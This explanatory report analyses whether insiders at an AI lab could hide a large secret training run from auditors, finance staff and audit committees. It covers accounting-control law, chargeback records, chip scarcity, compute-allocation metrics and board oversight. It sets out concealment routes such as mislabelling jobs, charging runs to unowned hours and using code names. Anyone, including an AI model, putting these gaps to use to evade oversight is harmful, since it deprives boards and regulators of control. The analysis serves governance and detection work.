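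A hidden training run may fit the law better than a hack does. Donnelley's hackers looked around inside its systems and copied data, whereas insiders training a secret model would use up computing time the company had bought for hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress took the wording of the four controls from the auditing standards of the time, which counted the paperwork authorising an asset's use as a form of access to it, alongside physical access. In a 1983 case, a federal court in Georgia found that a coin dealer had broken this law partly because it left its vault open to all employees. A cluster that any senior researcher can fill without anyone else's approval resembles that vault, although the coins could disappear, while the chips would still be in their racks after a secret run.

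The answer might also depend on how the lab gets its chips. Chips that Alphabet owns are plainly assets. Leasing machines also puts an asset on the balance sheet, the right to use them. But the FASB regards a purchased service as an asset only for the moment when the company receives and uses it, so a lab that buys computing as a cloud service would have a good argument that it had no asset to guard. It would be odd if the legality of the same secret run depended on whether the lab owned, leased or bought its computing as a service.

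Even on the widest reading, the controls only have to keep access within management's *general* authorisation. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic assigns its shared pool of capacity wherever it is most productive. In a lab that works this way, whoever assigns the chips probably has general authority to decide which research gets them, so a run they keep quiet about may still be authorised.

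### When the people hiding the run are the management

The statute refers to authorisation by "management" but doesn't define the term. On a literal reading, a chief executive who orders a secret training run has given that authorisation.

The SEC hasn't read it that way. The oil company Andeavor bought back $250 million of its own shares in 2018, shortly before it agreed to a takeover at a much higher price. Its board had authorised buybacks only when the company held no important unpublished information. The legal department approved the purchase without asking the chief executive how likely the takeover was. In 2020 Andeavor paid $20 million to settle a charge that its accounting controls were inadequate. Charter Communications paid $25 million in 2023 over buyback plans that didn't meet conditions its board had set. In both cases the SEC treated the board's conditions as limits on what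 management was authorised to do. Peirce dissented both times, on much the same grounds as in Donnelley.

These cases are easier than a training run would be, because a share buyback is a transaction. But they suggest that a lab's directors could make a large secret run a breach of the law on accounting controls by resolving that the board must approve any run above a certain size. The chief executive's general authority over research would then not cover such runs. Without such a resolution, the executive could plausibly say that choosing what to train is their job.

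This matters most where founders keep control. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the general vote, and its chief executive and president both sit on the board, which the president chairs. But a trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders' votes don't by themselves authorise anything the company does with its chips, so in a hypothetical case where executives there hid a run, the relevant question would be what the whole board had delegated to them. The trust-elected majority would constrain them, but only partly, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi.

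The law also makes individuals, including chief executives, personally liable for knowingly getting around a company's accounting controls or falsifying its records. A secret training run that required a forged approval would break this law, but one that needed no approval probably would not.

### Lying to the auditor

A company's officers and directors may not make materially false or misleading statements to its auditor, or leave out material facts that the auditor needs to avoid being misled. The SEC tightened this rule in 2003, as Sarbanes-Oxley required. Officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction also may not coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor if they should have known that this could make the accounts materially misleading.

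"Officer" includes vice-presidents and people who do similar work, so it would cover many heads of research. An engineer isn't an officer, but the rule still applies if they give the auditor a false project description on a vice-president's instructions.

Materiality limits this rule as it limits the audit. Suppose the auditor asks about a large job in the log and the head of research falsely says that the board approved it. If the job was research and the accounts record it as research, a defence lawyer would say that the lie couldn't have made the accounts misleading. A prosecutor might answer that an auditor who had heard the truth would have stopped trusting the head of research and tested far more of the records. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger the more the auditor relied on the head of research for other evidence, such as the split between research and customers.

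A company that tells its auditor "It's confidential" has not lied, but the auditor can insist on an answer and can refuse to give a clean opinion if the missing information is relevant to the accounts.

This rule does not cover private labs, so lying to a private lab's auditor is not in itself a breach of the securities rules. The lab's managers still sign a letter to the auditor confirming that they have provided all relevant information, and false accounts that persuade someone to invest or lend can be fraud under general law.

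### When an auditor must report illegal acts

Auditors of listed companies have a duty that comes into play if they find signs of law-breaking. Section 10A of the Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, works in steps:

1. The auditor becomes aware of information suggesting that an illegal act has or may have occurred. It doesn't matter whether the act affects the accounts materially.
2. The auditor works out whether the act is likely to have occurred and what it could cost the company, including fines.
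3. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
4. If the act is material to the accounts, management and the board don't fix it, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign as a result, the auditor reports this to the full board.
5. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so itself within another business day, whether or not it resigns.

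The early steps could be useful against a hidden run because they apply even if the accounts contain no error. But the run must be illegal, and until recently it was hard to name a law that a secret run on a company's own chips would break.

AI legislation may be changing that. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of 400 million accelerator-hours would take about 7 × 10²⁶, assuming each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If the insiders never put their model through the lab's published process, the lab would probably be in breach. An auditor who learned of this would have to treat it as a possible illegal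 act and make sure the audit committee knew, even though the act's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be trivial to the company.

Auditors don't have to look for breaches of this sort. Section 10A requires them to design procedures only for illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts, such as tax evasion. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed requiring auditors to do more to identify laws whose violation could materially affect the accounts, including indirectly through fines. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost and said that auditors aren't lawyers, and the PCAOB stopped work on the proposal in late 2024. The wider duty probably wouldn't have covered the California law anyway, because its fines are too small to materially affect the accounts.

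At a private lab, the auditor would tell the directors about suspected law-breaking, but professional confidentiality would normally stop it from telling anyone outside the lab. If the directors did nothing, the auditor could resign.

### Secrecy that the law allows

Some companies legitimately hide projects from most of their staff and from investors. Under section 13(b)(3) of the books-and-records law, a company or person cooperating with a federal agency on national-security matters is exempt from the books-and-records provisions for what they do on the agency's instructions.

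The head of the agency must issue a specific written directive, under authority from the president, that sets out the facts justifying it. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing, and each October the agency must send the congressional intelligence committees a summary of the directives it has issued. In 2006 President George W. Bush delegated his authority under this section to the Director of National Intelligence. A manager who told the finance department that a training run was classified would not meet any of these conditions.

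The exemption lifts only the duties on records and accounting controls, so a listed company must still publish accounts that follow the accounting rules. A separate SEC rule requires companies to leave classified details out of their filings, so investors usually see the money involved but not the project.

In January 2025 the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin reported $1.7 billion of losses on classified programmes for the last quarter of 2024, including about $1.3 billion on a missile programme and $410 million on a programme in its aircraft business. In July 2025 it reported another $950 million loss on the aircraft programme. Shareholders learned the amounts, the divisions, the type of contract and that costs had exceeded expectations, but not what Lockheed was building.

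Even when investors can't identify a missile programme, many other people know what it is. The government ordered it and pays for it, and Pentagon auditors with security clearances examine the costs of classified contracts. Lockheed's board has a committee of directors with clearances that oversees classified work. Nobody outside the group would know about a hidden training run, even though the accounts might show investors as much about it as about the missile programme.

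The losses appeared in Lockheed's results only because accounting rules require a company to record the whole expected loss on a contract as soon as it foresees one. Lockheed's profitable classified programmes are included in its divisions' ordinary sales and costs. Research at an AI lab has no contract price for its costs to exceed, so a training run that went badly over budget would only add to that year's research expense.

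## What would finance staff notice?

Finance staff are better placed than auditors to notice a hidden run. A research project at a lab usually has a budget, and finance staff compare its spending with that budget every month. They also see requests, forecasts and figures for individual teams that don't appear in the published accounts. Auditors mainly look for wrong entries, whereas a finance analyst may have to explain why a team used more computing than it planned, even if every entry is right.

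### The records on a finance desk

Labs publish little about how they budget for computing, but large buyers of computing typically keep records like these.

| Record | What finance staff see | What a hidden run would disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | A team's projects for the year and the accelerator-hours each one needs | Nothing, unless somebody asks for the hours in advance and gives a reason |
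| Capital-spending approval | The case for buying chips or building a data centre | Very little, because the lab buys chips for general use |
| Purchase order | The supplier, the quantity, the price and who asked | Only orders for extra or replacement capacity |
| Capacity forecast | The chips due each month and the teams due to get them | The chips arrive, but some teams get fewer than the forecast promised |
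| Charges to teams | The hours each team used, multiplied by an internal price | One team's hours rise, or the hours with no owner do |
| Monthly comparison | Planned and actual figures, with reasons for large differences | Projects slip and some teams underuse their budgets, while total spending stays on plan |

If insiders use chips the lab already has, any trace will probably be in the forecasts, the charges to teams and the monthly comparisons.

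### Charging teams by the hour

Many companies charge their teams for shared computing. Finance staff set an internal price by dividing the total cost by the hours they expect teams to use, then bill each team for its hours. Accountants call this chargeback if the money comes out of the team's budget, and showback if the team only receives a report of what it used.

Take a lab with a million chips, which gives it 8.76 billion accelerator-hours a year. At an assumed internal price of $2.50 an hour, the lab has to recover $21.9 billion from its teams. A run on 100,000 chips for 100 days uses 240 million hours, or $600 million at that price. Somebody has to bear the charge:

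- If it goes to a team with a budget of a billion hours, the run uses up 24% of the team's year. The team has to drop other work or overspend, and its finance analyst will want to know why.
- If it goes to a reserve that the head of research controls, no team overspends. The reserve runs down faster than planned, which an analyst would see only if finance staff track it.
- If it goes to nobody, the lab has to recover the same $21.9 billion from 8.52 billion hours, and the internal price rises from $2.50 to about $2.57. The other teams would be paying for the run, but few managers would query seven cents.

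Ordinary companies often can't say who used all their computing. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage cloud costs, describes companies at its highest maturity level as able to assign more than 90% of their cloud spending to an owner and forecast the total to within about 12%. A run that takes 2.7% of a year's hours would fit inside either margin.

Survey results suggest that many companies fall short of that level, although the surveys rarely ask about attribution directly. Companies surveyed by the software firm Flexera in 2025 estimated that they wasted 27% of their cloud infrastructure spending. In a 2025 CloudZero survey, only about half of respondents were confident that they could judge the return on their AI spending. Both firms sell tools for managing these costs, so they benefit if the problem looks large. In the FinOps Foundation's surveys, the share of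 cost teams that manage AI spending rose from 31% in 2024 to 63% in 2025 and 98% in 2026, though managing a bill is easier than tracing all of it to projects.

A frontier lab should do better than these companies, because computing is its biggest cost and comes from a handful of suppliers. But labs may give chips to internal teams directly instead of charging them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that senior leaders split the company's chips between research and products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divide research's share. A small operations team moves the chips around. If that is the whole process, finance staff would mostly learn the result afterwards from usage reports.

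### Scarce chips

The best reason to expect somebody to notice a hidden run is that a lab doesn't have enough chips for all the work it wants to do. Even if the run adds nothing to the bill, it has to take chips from someone else's work, and that person probably has a deadline and can complain to a manager.

Anthropic's draft prospectus supports the claim about scarcity. The Indian Express reports that the company expects demand for advanced AI to be limited "principally by the availability of compute", and that its safety research competes with model development for computing, money and researchers.

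Taking the chips from customers would be expensive. Anthropic told investors that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, including research, in the third quarter of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. In the first half of the year, computing for customers cost about $2.38 billion and revenue was $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar. At that rate, moving $600 million of computing from customers to a hidden run would cost about $4 billion in sales. The true loss would be smaller, because the lab would cut free use and its least profitable customers first, but finance staff preparing quarterly results would investigate a fall of even $1 billion.

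If the run takes chips from research instead, the lab loses no revenue, and the evidence is delayed projects. A team that expected 30,000 chips in March gets 20,000, its model is ready in June instead of April, and its manager explains the delay in the monthly review. Finance staff may be the only people outside the technical leadership who see several of these explanations side by side. If five teams all say they are short of chips and no team has more than planned, the missing chip time has gone somewhere that isn't in the plan.

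However, research teams at AI labs often complain about computing shortages, and most shortages have ordinary causes. Suppliers deliver late, a promising experiment gets priority, or a popular new product needs more chips than anyone forecast. Fast growth also makes a shortage harder to see. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. A lab growing that quickly adds about 10% to its capacity each month. If a hidden run took a tenth of the chips, everyone else would have about as much computing as they had a month earlier, and they might reasonably blame a late delivery.

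### How large is the gap?

The run's 240 million chip-hours are 2.7% of what a million chips can supply in a year, the same as leaving the whole fleet idle for ten days. But the run lasts only 100 days and uses 10% of the chips during that time. Finance staff who compare planned and actual use every month would therefore see a percentage difference nearly four times as large as staff who look at the year as a whole.

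Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs already had fleets of about this size at the end of 2025. It measures them in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip. The table is based on the assumptions that the hidden run uses 100,000 H100s and that the fleet doesn't grow.

| Lab | Estimated fleet (H100 equivalents) | Run's share of a year's hours | Run's share while it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
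| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 2.7% | 10.0% |

These estimates are rough. Epoch's range for Anthropic is about 840,000 to 1.7 million, so the run's share while it lasts could be anywhere from 6% to 12%. The fleets have also grown in 2026, so the same run would now be a smaller share.

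Finance staff could also badly misjudge how much computing a project used if they added up raw hours across different types of chip. Epoch counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s, so a run on 100,000 of them would use around a fifth of Anthropic's estimated computing. Anthropic trains and serves its models on four families of chips, according to Willison's notes on its presentation to investors before its listing.

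Whether finance staff can spot a gap of this size depends on how much computing the lab normally loses. Published figures suggest that it loses a good deal:

- Google reported in 2023 that its largest training job for the first Gemini model spent 97% of its time on useful work, up from 85% in earlier models.
- Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days the job had 419 unexpected interruptions, although more than 90% of the time was still productive.
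- Microsoft researchers studied one of the company's shared clusters in 2019 and found that jobs which failed, or which somebody stopped early, had used about 55% of the chip time. The cluster was much smaller than a frontier lab's, and stopping a job early is often sensible.
- Epoch estimates that only 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, and 74% of Meta's, mainly because new chips take time to install.

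A loss of 2.7% is small next to these, but most of the losses are easy to explain. A failed job still has an owner in the log, and a company's own staff know which chips are waiting to be installed. Analysts can also subtract losses that stay steady. Suppose 8% of a lab's hours are always unaccounted for. If that figure rises to 18% for three months and then drops back, an analyst who plots it every month will see the change clearly, but the annual figure would be 10.7%, which could be mistaken for a bad year.

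A run logged as ordinary research leaves no such gap, so the analyst would have to notice that the project itself is odd.

### Can a lab sort its computing by purpose?

Anthropic has shown that a lab can break down its research computing in more detail than its accounts require. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes that labs publish how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate their computing.

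As an example of the last of these, the company sorted one week's computing, from 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6% of the computing for AI research and development went to safety work, such as studying how models work internally and testing them for dangerous behaviour. The share was 12% for research that AI agents directed. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that when computing helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work, so the safety figures are conservative.

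A lab that can measure safety's 6% share of research computing should be able to detect a much larger use. If two-thirds of a million-chip fleet is doing research, a hidden run on 100,000 chips would take about 15% of research computing while it lasted, two and a half times safety's share. If the run took chips evenly from all research, safety's share would fall from 6% to about 5.1%.

But there are reasons not to read too much into the figure. Someone can sort jobs into safety and capabilities without knowing which model each job trained, so a hidden run would count as capabilities work. If the lab sampled one random week of the year, the chance that it overlapped with a 100-day run would be a little under 30%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for these measurements, and that Anthropic calls computing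 an imperfect measure of safety effort.

Anthropic thinks computing is worth measuring partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The total number of computing hours seems easier to verify than what the hours were used for.

### Labels and code names

Most finance staff can't read training code, so they rely on what technical teams write in the log. A job called "post-training evaluation, batch 7" could be an evaluation or a hidden training run. An analyst can check that its hours add up and that someone approved its cost code, but would need an engineer to confirm what it did. If the only engineers who know are the ones hiding the run, they will give the analyst a plausible but false answer.

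Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log all its workloads, with details such as the user, chip type, model, data and hours, so that outsiders can check whether a company has really slowed down. They argue that a company with a strong reason to cheat could defeat a basic version. They think extra safeguards could reduce the error in sorting a whole company's computing to about 6%. In a million-chip fleet, 6% of a year's computing is 526 million chip-hours, more than twice what the hidden run uses. The 6% isn't an estimate of how often a single run would escape notice, but it suggests that even a purpose-built log would be fairly imprecise.

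Some of the difficulty comes from how activities are categorized. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify activities perfectly, and they warn that companies may reframe their activities to fit a definition. Someone inside a company could also reframe activities when describing them to an analyst.

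The analyst's sense of what counts as a large project may also go out of date. In the same investor presentation, Anthropic described improvements it calls compute multipliers. With a fourfold multiplier, a lab can train the same model with a quarter of the computing. The hidden run would then need 60 million hours, or 0.7% of the fleet's annual total, instead of 240 million.

Labs also keep legitimate projects secret from most of their own staff. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted information about the model it later released as o1, code-named Strawberry. Staff who worked on it had to check that a colleague was also in the "tent" before discussing it in a shared part of the office. It is therefore quite normal for an analyst to find a large project with a code name and no description. The obvious next step is to ask somebody outside the project who is cleared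 to know about it. If nobody outside the project is cleared, the analyst has much better reason to worry, since even a very secret product normally has a sponsor elsewhere in the company.

### The finance chief's position

An analyst with an unanswered question would normally take it to the chief financial officer, who can press other executives for an answer. How well this works depends on the CFO's standing, which was in some doubt at OpenAI in 2026.

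The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Sam Altman left his finance chief, Sarah Friar, out of a meeting with a major investor about buying servers. Friar was reporting to Fidji Simo, another senior executive, although most finance chiefs report to the chief executive. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), which draws on the same report, says Friar had questioned whether the company's revenue could support a plan to spend about $600 billion on servers. It says the tension had led Altman to exclude her from several discussions of infrastructure and funding.

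Both accounts come from one outlet's reporting, and both executives have said publicly that they agree on the company's computing strategy. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July, so the reporting line has presumably changed since then. The dispute was also about how many servers to buy, a decision finance chiefs expect to take part in. Researchers choose training runs much later and less formally, so if a finance chief can miss discussions about buying servers, it would not be surprising if she knew little about training runs. However, Friar did raise her objections, and journalists heard about them within weeks, so even an argument among executives was hard to keep quiet.

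Other labs have had trouble keeping a finance chief. Mike Liberatore, for example, left xAI in July 2025 after about three months in the job. A new finance chief needs time to learn what normal computing use looks like, and so is less likely to notice something abnormal.

The problem is more serious if the chief executive is helping to hide the run, because the finance chief then reports to someone who can declare the project confidential and end the discussion. Finance staff could still go to the directors, and listed companies must have a channel for such complaints, but staff who complained would be risking their jobs.

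### Protection for staff who speak up

US law protects some of these people, depending on what they report and who employs them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. It covers reports to a supervisor as well as to a federal agency. An employee fired for such a report has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can win reinstatement and back pay. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the employee doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

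Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, only people who report to the SEC can get double back pay, or a reward of 10% to 30% of what the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. An analyst who tells only the finance chief would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

Suppose an analyst at a listed lab finds 240 million hours of training labelled as customer work and tells a supervisor. The SEC's ban on false records applies to any amount, so the law very likely protects the analyst. If the label correctly reads "research" and the analyst's only concern is that the board may not know, it is much harder to say which SEC rule the insiders have broken. The analyst needs only a reasonable belief, but it must be that someone broke one of the laws on the list.

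Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection generally doesn't cover staff at a private lab like OpenAI. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, protects employees of any company who report suspected breaches of state or federal law to a government agency or a supervisor. The state's frontier AI law adds protection for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which would leave out most finance analysts. An analyst who had reason to think insiders had skipped the lab's published safety process could still use the broader state law, but finance analysts would rarely know whether that had happened.

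An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, and the SEC has enforced it against private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that its severance agreements made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

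## What would reach the board's audit committee?

An analyst at a listed lab who doesn't trust the finance chief can take concerns directly to the audit committee, which also hears from the external auditor and from management. The committee would probably learn of a hidden run that left a large error in the lab's accounts, or of a manager who withheld records the auditor needed. It probably wouldn't learn of a run that the accounts correctly showed as research, unless somebody told a director.

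### The committee's duties at a listed company

Sarbanes-Oxley ordered the SEC to make stock exchanges refuse companies without a proper audit committee. The SEC did so in 2003 with Rule 10A-3, which it explained in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The current text, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, has five main requirements:

- *Independence.* Members must be directors who take no fees from the company except for board work. They can't be "affiliated" with it, which roughly means controlling it or working for whoever does. A director who owns up to 10% of the voting shares and isn't an executive passes the second test.
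- *The auditor.* The committee hires, pays and oversees the external auditor, and settles its disagreements with management over financial reporting.
- *Complaints.* The committee must have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously.
- *Advisers.* The committee can hire its own lawyers and other experts.
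- *Money.* The company has to pay for the auditor and the advisers, and the committee decides how much is appropriate.

Nasdaq, which lists Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, includes these requirements in its Rule 5605, as Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019) explains. Nasdaq also requires at least three members who can read financial statements, one of them with experience in finance or accounting, but no member has to know how a lab trains a model.

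The complaints channel could bring a hidden run to the committee even if the accounts are correct. But the rule covers concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters", and an engineer who came across an unexplained model might not see it as an accounting matter. Many companies run a single hotline for every kind of misconduct, and whoever sorts the calls might send a complaint about a secret model to the legal department, or even to the research managers it concerned.

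### Newly listed and controlled companies

A newly listed company's audit committee must have one independent member from the start, a majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. For Anthropic, the 90-day and one-year deadlines fall in about mid-February and mid-November 2027. Only the independence requirement is delayed, so the committee must control the auditor and have a complaints procedure from the day of listing.

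Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is a "controlled company", which under Nasdaq's rules means that one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, traces this status to the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Controlled companies don't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for executive pay and nominating directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

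The SEC exempts some foreign companies and issuers of asset-backed securities from the audit committee rule, but not controlled companies. After the first year, neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, could sit on Anthropic's audit committee.

A founder could still have some influence over who sits on the audit committee. Nominating committees commonly recommend directors for board committees, and if Anthropic's does, Daniela Amodei has a say in who oversees the auditor, though she would have to choose among directors who meet the independence test.

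Anthropic has few directors who could sit on an audit committee. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board as of early October: the two Amodeis, the investors' representative Yasmin Razavi, three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and an empty seat. Liddell and Narasimhan also make up the safety and risk committee, according to The Standard. Unless someone fills the empty seat, a three-member audit committee without the Amodeis has to include at least one member of the safety and risk committee.

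A director who sits on both the safety and audit committees might notice that a large project in the research costs was missing from the safety committee's papers on the models the lab had tested. This would only work if the audit committee's papers on research costs named the projects.

### What private labs have instead

Rule 10A-3 doesn't apply to OpenAI. A private company can choose to have an audit committee, and investors often ask for one. But management may in practice pick the auditor, and the company doesn't have to set up an anonymous complaints channel. Auditors of private companies must still report their main findings to the people who oversee the company, usually the board.

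OpenAI is unusual because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. California requires charities with revenue of $2 million or more to have an audit committee that excludes staff, the president and the treasurer. This law probably covers the foundation, but the committee's duties concern the charity's own audit, and OpenAI's chips and cloud contracts belong to the business.

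Investors can also negotiate for a seat on the board, as Anthropic's did before it listed. A director with that much money at stake has a good reason to ask how the company uses its computing. But investors may ask mainly about what affects the value of their shares, so they might not ask about a secret model that cost them nothing extra.

### What the auditor must tell the committee

The PCAOB's *AS 1301* lists what the auditor of a listed company has to tell the audit committee. The table applies the main items to a hidden run that the lab correctly records as research, and to one that somebody mislabels as customer work.

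| What the auditor reports | If the lab records the run as research | If somebody labels it as customer work |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risks identified in planning | At most, the risk that the lab divides its computing costs wrongly | The same, which at least points to the right account |
| How managers make critical estimates, and any signs of bias | How the lab divides the cost, but not which models it trained | Possibly an unexplained change in the division |
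| Significant unusual transactions and their business purpose | Nothing, since buying computing is normal business for a lab | Nothing, unless the insiders also made an odd deal |
| Errors the company did not correct | Nothing | The amount, if it is above the "clearly trivial" floor |
| Errors the auditor caught and the company corrected | Nothing | The amount, and what it implies about the company's reporting |
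| Disagreements with management | Nothing, since nobody disputes the accounting | A dispute, if managers defend the label |
| Serious difficulties during the audit | A refusal to explain the run, but only if the auditor needed the explanation | The same, and the auditor is more likely to need it |
| Complaints about accounting | Only if somebody complains and the auditor hears of it | The same |

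The errors in the table work as a warning only if the run is large relative to the company. At a lab with a materiality threshold of $100 million, recording $600 million of a run's costs under the wrong heading would be an error that needed correcting, and the committee would hear about it. At Alphabet, a mislabelled run on the company's own chips would probably fall below the "clearly trivial" floor, so the auditor might never add it to the list of errors.

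Even when the error is on the list, the committee may see only a line such as "cost of revenue overstated by $600 million, research understated by the same amount". That line describes the accounting error correctly, but a director would have to ask who classified the spending as cost of revenue and why.

The item about difficulties is the most promising for exposing a run recorded as research. The auditor must report "an unwillingness by management to provide information needed" for the audit. Suppose the auditor asks about an enormous job in the log and the head of research says it is confidential. If the auditor has only that person's word that the job was research, the refusal leaves the audit short of evidence, and the auditor should tell the committee. If detailed logs show that the job trained a model, the auditor doesn't need to know which model, and may not think the refusal is worth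 reporting. So the committee might get less warning at a lab with better logs.

Auditors can tell the committee more than the standard requires. An uneasy auditor could call the committee's chair and describe the job, and many would rather do that than keep quiet. But auditors often fail to pass on even the required items. In *Audit Committee Communications*, PCAOB staff report that they keep finding "a large number of deficiencies". These include missing paperwork as well as missing warnings, so their number may overstate how often committees miss something important.

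The committee might also hear about a run too late. The auditor has to raise all these matters before signing the yearly report, which for most large companies means by February. Auditors usually also meet the committee each quarter, but a 100-day run could easily end before anyone mentioned it.

### What management tells the committee

Management also sends the committee papers, and the committee's charter guides what goes into them. The published charter of Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee covers the accounts, the external auditor, internal audit, legal compliance and major risks, including data privacy and security. A secret model could come under major risks, but none of these duties calls for a list of training runs.

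Management's reports on capital spending tend to use the same categories as the accounts. Alphabet, for example, told investors in 2025 that roughly 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking. Boards normally approve a yearly budget and the largest contracts. The audit committee then sees spending against the budget, large commitments, and judgements such as how long servers will last. Its papers presumably give more detail than investors get, perhaps by site and supplier, but they would still describe what the company bought. A presentation on AI strategy to the whole board would be more likely to cover how researchers used the chips.

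Directors have little time for any of this. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2025) surveyed 237 people, mostly on the boards of large US listed companies. Their audit committees' quarterly meetings averaged two hours and 28 minutes, down from two hours and 44 minutes the year before. That comes to about ten hours a year. If Alphabet's committee spent all ten hours on the company's planned 2026 capital spending, it would have about three minutes per billion dollars.

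Most respondents were content with this, and 88% agreed they had enough time to cover the agenda. But 40% thought better presentations would make meetings more effective, and 29% wanted better papers beforehand. The Center for Audit Quality returned to these complaints in *Voices from the Audit Committee* (2026), based on conversations with 27 directors. Deloitte's account of audit chairs' views warns that the growing volume and complexity of meeting materials can make problems harder to spot.

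Audit committees also don't usually oversee AI. In the 2025 survey, 58% of respondents said the full board oversaw it and 20% said the audit committee did, up from 14% in 2024. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) found that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, such as audit or governance. If one committee oversees finances and another oversees AI, each might assume the other would notice an unapproved model.

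*Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reports that audit committees are doing more to oversee AI, but their members are still preparing for the work. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, published in September 2026, found that 82% of respondents called their AI oversight emerging or limited, and 70% named technology as the skill their committee most needed. These surveys mostly cover companies that buy AI, and directors of an AI lab probably know much more about it. The Center for Audit Quality represents audit firms and Deloitte sells advice to boards, so both stand to gain if committees feel unprepared.

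### Can directors press further?

Directors have ample legal power to find out more. Delaware, where Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, lets any director of a private or listed company inspect its books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. A listed company's audit committee can also hire an outside expert at the company's expense, and committee charters commonly let members speak to any employee.

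The committee could also ask the internal auditors, who in many companies report to it directly. Their work isn't limited to financially material amounts, so they could check who can start a very large computing job and who hears about it. In the 2025 survey, 82% of respondents thought their company could get more value from internal audit. Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require companies to have internal auditors.

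Directors' main difficulty is knowing what to ask. Even if a director asks "Are there any large training runs we haven't discussed?", the answer will come from the managers who run the training, and the director may not be able to judge it. An outside engineer with access to the job log would give a better answer. But hiring one signals distrust of the research managers, so a director needs some reason for suspicion first, and won't have one if the run is well hidden.

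Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible, because part-time directors can't check everything, but it means that a director who accepts a false answer from the head of research has usually done nothing wrong.

Courts expect boards to ask for reports on the risks that matter most. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held ice-cream maker, killed three people. Managers had known about positive listeria tests, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors, because the complaint supported an inference that they had made no effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring food safety.

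By analogy, an AI lab's board should have some regular way to hear about the lab's most powerful models. The analogy isn't perfect, since selling contaminated food is illegal and a secret training run may not be. If the board required such reports, managers could still falsify them, but leaving out a billion-dollar run would then plainly deceive the directors, which is harder to excuse than not mentioning a run when no report was required.

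### OpenAI's board in 2023

The best-documented dispute over what an AI lab told its directors happened at OpenAI. In 2023 a charity's board controlled the company and didn't answer to shareholders. Three of the board's six members worked at the company. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

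Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

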